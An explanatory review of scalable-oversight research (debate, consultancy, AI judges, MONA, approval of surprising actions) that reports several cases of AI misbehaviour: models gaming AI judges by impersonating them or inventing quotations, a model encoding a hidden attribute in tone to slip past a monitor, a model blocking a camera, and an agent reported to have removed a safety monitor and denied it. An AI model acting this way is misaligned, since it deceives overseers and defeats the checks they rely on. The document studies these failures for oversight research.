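In the 2022 experiments, people who talked with a model answered more questions correctly than people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people wrote fewer messages to the model for questions they got right (4.5 on average) than for questions they got wrong (5.6). A less encouraging explanation for the higher scores is that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer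 and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations.

That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, even if no one catches the model in a mistake. However, it fails for actions that are right but look wrong. For example, a lay rater who is sure that good therapists comfort crying patients sees no reason to defer to the model.

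Recchia and colleagues then asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that most but not all of the answers were right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions to look into. Participants without the list got 74% right and those with it got 73%, but accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

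Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. One explained that nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But a lay rater who starts out convinced that a therapist is unkind could search in the same way, find articles about the importance of empathy, and end up more convinced.

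### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, one AI model argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, so the model defends the wrong one half the time. The judge reads the model's argument, asks it questions and decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

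In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Each presents its case, answers the other's points over several rounds, and may take questions from the judge, who then picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models by rewarding the winner. They expected honest debaters to have an advantage because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

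Suppose a lay judge must decide whether an ambulance crew acted correctly. A man has a stab wound in the abdomen and a systolic blood pressure of 84, and the crew gives him no fluid on the ten-minute drive to a surgeon. The judge has read only this summary, but both debaters have read the full ambulance record and can point the judge to any line in it.

| Round | Case against the crew | Case for the crew | What the judge can settle |
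|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A healthy pressure is about 120, and organs fail if it falls too far. | Guidelines accept 80 to 90 until a surgeon stops the bleeding, because a higher pressure can dislodge a clot. | Very little, because both points are true. |
| 2 | That advice does not apply to head injuries, and the man fell when he was stabbed. | That is correct, but he shows no sign of a head injury. | The verdict now depends on one fact. |
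| 3 | Nobody has scanned his head. | According to the record, he landed on his side, stayed awake and has equal pupils. | The record favors the crew. |

The judge can reach the right verdict without knowing anything about clots. If the record had listed unequal pupils, the crew's critic would have pointed to that line and deserved to win.

In a consultancy about the man with unequal pupils, a model assigned to defend the crew could cite the guidelines but omit the exception, and a lay judge would not know to ask about the man's head. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges in earlier experiments with human consultants were often wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

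The debate works because it narrows the disagreement to a line that anyone can read. A debate about the door-handle question would be harder to settle, because no record shows whether one more answer will strengthen this person's doubt. The judge would have to weigh evidence from treatment trials and relatives' reassurance, which is the kind of task a lay judge already needed help with.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

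Lay raters who see a crying patient form an opinion before they hear any argument. Early experiments did not test judges with strong prior opinions. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) began with no strong view on the questions, which were about short stories they had not read.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific mainstream and 34 skeptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o.

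Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people across five experiments. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate or took part in a consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

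| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Ten technical topics | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The summary of the COVID-19 study lists improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics. These figures are debate's final leads over consultancy, and the lead among skeptics could be due to chance. Both groups finished debate about 7 points above where they started.

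The consultancies also show that one capable advocate can easily mislead people. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. Consultants who argued for the right answer persuaded three quarters of the judges who had begun with the wrong one.

Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. Debate would therefore probably be less likely to correct a lay rater who is certain that exposure therapy is cruel than one who is unsure.

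### How good is 57.6%?

After the debate, judges chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Debate probably improved their judgment (p = 0.028), but they may still have been no better than guessing.

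A majority vote would fix the judges' remaining errors only if those errors were random. Judges would also average 57.6% if they were right 80% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 24% of the time on the rest. The majority would then be wrong on two fifths of the questions, probably including those about actions that look wrong to most people.

Carro and colleagues found that combining judges helped. When they regrouped the judges' answers and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Even the best of these methods was wrong about a third of the time. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate didn't help, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

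A developer could also keep only the most confident verdicts. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Experts had not checked the statements, so the answer key was less reliable than a sandwiching test requires.

### AI models as judges

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so most recent work uses a weaker AI model as the judge. When Carro and colleagues tested several such judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

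Debate could also entrench a false belief. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false view of the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% under the same instruction. Accuracy remained low for both models, but being told to hold a belief may affect a model differently from having learned it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. The study compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its own solution. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when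 it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. An updated post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and finds that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so developers may not need long debates. In the three successful pairings, the critic led judges to accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, but they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Rejecting a correct answer is the mistake lay raters make about exposure therapy, so these gains may not carry over to such cases.

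A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that a critic who is free to agree helps with grading rather than acting as an opponent. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial and said they also wanted to test competitive versions.

Other researchers think competition itself is the problem. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models work together on expert-level questions where exactly one of them had the right answer. The procedure, called disagreement resolution, has four steps:

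1. Each model gives its answer and its reasons.
2. Each looks for the crux, the specific point that explains why they disagree.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or reach five rounds, and then a weaker model judges the result.

In the stabbing case, the two models could agree as soon as they checked the record for signs of a head injury.

| Help given to the weaker judge | Correct answers |
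|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judge added very little to the last result, because it accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, although the judge did not know which model that was. The method also did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. Its main danger is an agreement trap, in which the model with the right answer gives it up. If both models wrongly regard reassurance as good care, they will have no disagreement to resolve.

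### Training models to win debates

The studies above test models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that such training can make judges' verdicts more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether it also produces better answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward.

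The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique, and the critic earned more reward the less the judge approved of the solution. The same model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques. The researchers kept the answer key out of this training and used it only to measure accuracy.

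| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. With the judge alone, it later fell while the reward kept rising, and by then the model was filling nearly all its solutions with comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. A small test in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found a similar pattern on ten coding questions, where selecting the solutions a judge rated highest lowered accuracy and adding a critic prevented the drop.

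The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Even critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to argue against nearly all of them, because only a rejection earned reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

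A critic trained this way could easily criticize the therapy scene by describing the patient crying, but the therapist's defender would have to explain exposure therapy within the word limit. Letting the defender reply would probably help. With the weakened judge, letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

### Objections to debate

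Debate is supposed to break a hard question into parts that a non-expert can judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) objects that some parts will still need judgment, and experts may disagree about them. In a trauma case, the remaining question might be how far a trial in patients with stab and gunshot wounds applies to a car crash victim. The paper accepts that breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is an open question whether this is true of the hardest tasks.

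The wrong side can also win when judges share a mistaken belief. A debater who argues against the therapist could appeal to the common belief that kindness means comfort, and every lay judge might agree. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which suggests varied juries as a remedy. There is some support for this among AI judges, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied judges but slightly lowered it in panels of copies of one model. For exposure therapy, people of different ages and countries might not be varied enough. The jury would need somebody without the shared belief, such as a patient who has recovered through the treatment.

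Persuasive skill is not evidence of truth either. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which language models were highly persuasive in one-on-one conversations, especially when they tailored their arguments to the other person's background. Supporters of debate can reply that the debaters are usually copies of one model and so equally skilled, which means any advantage one side has should come from the truth.

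That reply is fairly convincing when both sides are equally easy to explain. When a correct action looks wrong, the false argument against it often takes one sentence, while the true argument for it requires explaining some psychology or physiology. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that arguments may become too complex for the judge to follow, which would leave the debate in a stalemate. A lay judge who can't follow either side will probably rely on first impressions.

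### Facts and actions

None of these studies set out to test whether debate helps people judge actions. The judges assessed factual claims, stories, code, logic, mathematics and exam-style questions. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which used questions about images, notes that debates about actions in a complex environment would need different guidelines.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes somewhat closer with a sandwiching experiment on research plans, which are at least proposals to act. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Training on the weaker model's own grades produced 39% of the improvement from training on the expert's grades. When the weaker grader also learned from the expert's written feedback, training produced the full improvement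 with a tenth as many expert reviews. But the experiment involved no debate or human judges, and the plans were scored without being carried out.

Actions differ from factual questions in ways that matter for debate. The best evidence about an action may not exist yet, so neither debater can quote it. Some disputes about actions, such as whom to operate on first, are also partly about values, and in those disputes researchers have no expert answer to check the judge's decision against.

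Researchers can test the factual part now. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, and the ambulance case would fit that description well. Researchers could write such cases in pairs that share a summary, with signs of a head injury in only one of the full records. Lay judges would rate the crew's decision after a debate, after a consultancy or without help. Judges who always distrust low blood pressure, or always trust surprising decisions, would get one case in each pair wrong. Only judges who learned the deciding fact through the debate would reliably get both right.

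## How can an overseer tell a correct surprising action from a harmful one?

Unlike researchers running a debate experiment, an overseer who has to approve or stop a model's action has no answer key. If the overseer approves every harmful-looking action that the model says an expert would agree with, harmful actions could get through, because the model could make the same claim about them when it is mistaken or when training has rewarded it for sounding convincing. The same rule would excuse a therapist who is simply cold as well as one who withholds reassurance for a good reason.

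### Why most approved surprises may be harmful

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 proposals that alarm people, of which 50 are correct and 950 are harmful. A reviewer approves 80% of the correct proposals and 20% of the harmful ones. An expert approves 90% of the correct proposals and 5% of the harmful ones. The table also shows the same reviewer and expert in a specialist clinic, where 600 of 1,000 alarming proposals are correct.

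| Setting and reviewer | Correct proposals approved | Harmful proposals approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use, reviewer | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% |
| General use, expert | 45 of 50 | about 48 of 950 | 49% |
| Specialist clinic, reviewer | 480 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 86% |
| Specialist clinic, expert | 540 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 96% |

In general use, the reviewer judges four proposals in five correctly, yet most of the 230 approved proposals are harmful. The reason is the base rate, the share of proposals that were correct before anyone looked at them. A short formula shows how it works:

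odds that an approved proposal is correct = odds before review × (approval rate for correct proposals / approval rate for harmful ones)

The reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an action is correct by 4 (80% divided by 20%), and the expert's multiplies them by 18. If the odds start at 1 to 19, the expert's approval raises them only to 18 to 19, slightly worse than even. For 90% of approved actions to be correct, approval would have to multiply the odds by 171.

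In the clinic, patients have a diagnosis and have come for a treatment that looks harsh, so an alarming proposal is more often a good one. An approved proposal is therefore far more likely to be good there, even though the reviewer knows no more than before. A developer needs to estimate how often alarming proposals are good in each setting, for example by having specialists examine a random sample of them, including those that reviewers rejected.

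Whether to approve a surprising action depends on how much good or harm it could do, as well as how likely it is to be correct. In general use, the reviewer approves almost five harmful actions for every correct one, so approving them does more good than harm only if a correct action helps nearly five times as much as a harmful one hurts.

The approval rates can also get worse during training, so a test of the expert on last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. Bowkis and colleagues, writing about AI agents that do safety research, argue that training on human approval leaves errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect some errors to look unlike human ones. If the expert in the example came to approve 20% of harmful proposals instead of 5%, only 19% of the expert's approvals would be correct.

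### How professions handle alarming actions

Doctors and therapists often have to act in front of people who cannot tell whether the action is right. Several of their safeguards give an outsider something easier to judge than the action itself.

| Safeguard | Example | What a lay person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | A patient agrees to exposure exercises before they start | Whether she knew the reason for them and could stop |
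| Rules agreed in advance | A committee sets triage categories before any disaster | Whether the rule existed beforehand and responders applied it to everyone |
| Second opinion | Another specialist examines the case | Whether that person was qualified and independent |
| Stopping rule | An ambulance crew holds back fluid, but gives it if the systolic pressure falls below 70 | Whether the crew acted when the pressure reached the limit |
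| Review afterwards | A hospital compares its triage decisions with the patients' outcomes | Whether the review took place and what it counted |

Consent is a useful check on exposure therapy, because a relative who can hardly bear to watch a session can still find out whether the patient understood and wanted it. It is less useful in emergencies, where a badly injured patient may be unconscious and a patient passed over in triage has no reason to agree to that decision.

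Rules agreed in advance help more in triage. They stop a responder from inventing a reason to abandon a particular person. Lay people can help write them, because no one needs medical training to have a view on whether saving the most lives should come first.

With consent, agreed rules and stopping rules, a lay person can judge the procedure with almost no need to judge the act itself. This is only partly true of a second opinion, because telling who is qualified in a field takes some knowledge of it. How much a second opinion adds depends on whether the experts make separate mistakes. In the general-use example, if two independent experts both had to approve, about 43 proposals would pass and 94% of them would be correct. If the experts made exactly the same mistakes, the share of correct proposals would stay at 49%. For experts who trained together, it will usually be somewhere in between.

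A harmful action can pass a sound approval procedure. In the 1980s, heart patients could have consented to drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, and a second cardiologist could have agreed, before a trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. A review of outcomes has to cover many patients, because correct actions often end badly.

### Approval before the model acts

An AI model can likewise propose an action and wait for somebody to approve it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built such a procedure around g-AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. They compare it to clinics where a senior doctor must co-sign prescriptions, tests or referrals that a junior one proposes. It has three steps:

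1. The chatbot questions the patient but gives no diagnosis or personal advice. A second AI agent checks every message for advice that has slipped in.
2. The chatbot writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the write-up and the full conversation, edits whatever needs changing, and either authorizes the message or arranges to see the patient.

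The physician need not be present for the conversation but remains accountable for the decision. In a randomized study with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked under the same restrictions. The whole process also led to better decisions. Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates the clinicians because they were not used to the restrictions.

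These comparisons don't show whether the supervising physicians would have recognized a correct proposal that surprised them. They were suitable judges, with five or more years of experience and a history of supervising others. But an approver also has to notice what a proposal leaves out. In one case in the study, the chatbot's write-up didn't mention that the patient might need to go to the hospital.

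### Training on approval instead of outcomes

Approval can also serve as the reward in training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for models that act over many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model credit for everything that follows an action, so it can discover a long plan that scores well and that nobody understands. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what each step earns:

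- ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The overseer estimates how useful each step is without seeing what happens afterward. The model can still learn long plans, but only if every step looks useful to the overseer, and it gets no extra reward if a trick it sets up succeeds later.

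Farquhar and colleagues tried this on three tasks that they had designed so that a model could cheat over several steps.

| Task | How the model could cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write tests that are correct but too easy | High measured score, bad programs | Lower measured score, better programs |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the wording | Nationality changed the decisions | Nationality did not change them |
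| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera and push in a second box | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor almost never penalized it for doing so.

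These are small demonstrations. The language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the coding model that it was a bad programmer to leave training something to improve. MONA also doesn't fix a fault within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and a reply that reassures somebody about a door handle is the same kind of fault.

MONA's main drawback is that it makes correct actions that look wrong harder to learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think a model trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand.

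The lay rater who watched a therapist with a crying patient is in the same position. That rater thought the therapist should have reassured the patient, so a model trained on the rater's approval would learn to reassure, even if every patient who got no reassurance recovered. If a specialist rated the model instead, it would learn to use exposure. MONA limits a model to what its overseer understands, so the correct actions it can learn depend on who the overseer is.

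Farquhar and colleagues consider several ways to widen the overseer's understanding. The model could explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this also gives it more chances to mislead. The overseer could ask a team of researchers for the estimate, or set up a market in which people bet on the result. But traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so unintentionally reward the trick.

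They warn against letting the overseer see the consequences before judging an action, even though this would seem to help most with exposure therapy. When they based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the model being trained learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries. They raise this as an objection to hindsight feedback. Even if the simulator never sees the conversation, the simulated future depends on what the chatbot persuaded the user to do.

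Judging an action by its results can correct a rater who underestimates a good action, but it can also reward a model for making the results look good. Whether the rater's error or the model's manipulation is the greater danger depends on how much the model can influence the evidence. For example, a chatbot would find it hard to influence a trial run by independent doctors. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for models whose plans people can no longer follow, and did not recommend it for the models of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

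### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on how their models should behave when they disagree with a person. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude, Anthropic's model, thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. The document also says Claude should consider the user's long-term well-being as well as the immediate request, without being paternalistic.

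They are stricter about human oversight of AI. Claude doesn't have to obey every instruction, but it should not undermine the people who are entitled to check or stop it, even when it is confident in its reasoning. Their reason is that imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken views or harmful values, which people need to be able to find and correct.

For most other situations, Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to fixed rules. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. They also think excessive caution has real downsides. They favor firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit flexibility to manipulate the model.

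OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that closely fits the OCD case, in which a user might see on reflection that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise this and help the user think about it, but should not act as though the user had already decided. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. The model should also flag its disagreements and support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

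Under either document, a chatbot could explain to the person asking about the door handle why a sixth answer might not help. It is less clear what the chatbot should do if the person understands this and still insists on an answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

Advance consent would partly settle this case. A person in treatment could tell the chatbot, while calm, not to answer contamination questions more than once. If it later declined to answer again, it would be following the person's own decision rather than guessing what they really want. The person would still need a way to withdraw consent, as they would in a therapist's office, but they would be most tempted to use it when their anxiety was worst.

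Both documents describe intended behavior. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before publishing the Spec, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

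### Deference or discretion

A model that always defers gives up some correct actions. In general use, the reviewer from the calculation rejects 10 of the 50 correct proposals, and a ban on all alarming actions would block all 50 along with 950 harmful ones. In the clinic, the same ban would block 600 correct actions and 400 harmful ones. Waiting for approval also takes time, which an ambulance crew with a bleeding patient does not have. Rules agreed in advance can help, because specialists can approve a kind of action before an emergency, so that only the facts of the case need checking during it.

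The argument for giving a model discretion is that it may know more than its overseer, for example because it has read the full patient record. But somebody has to establish that its judgment is good, and that takes a lot of evidence. If specialists reviewed 300 of a model's surprising actions and found none harmful, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 1,000 harmful actions in 100,000. This estimate assumes that later situations resemble those in the review and that the specialists don't share the model's mistakes.

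Bowkis and colleagues point out that most fields learn by trial and error, which does not work when the first error could be catastrophic. Discretion is therefore easiest to justify where people can quickly notice and undo mistakes. If a tutor wrongly withholds an answer, the student loses a few minutes, and a test at the end of the week will show whether the tutor's hints are working. A chatbot that wrongly withholds comfort from a suicidal person may be unable to correct the mistake, so its developer has much stronger reasons to involve a clinician before letting it act on its own judgment.
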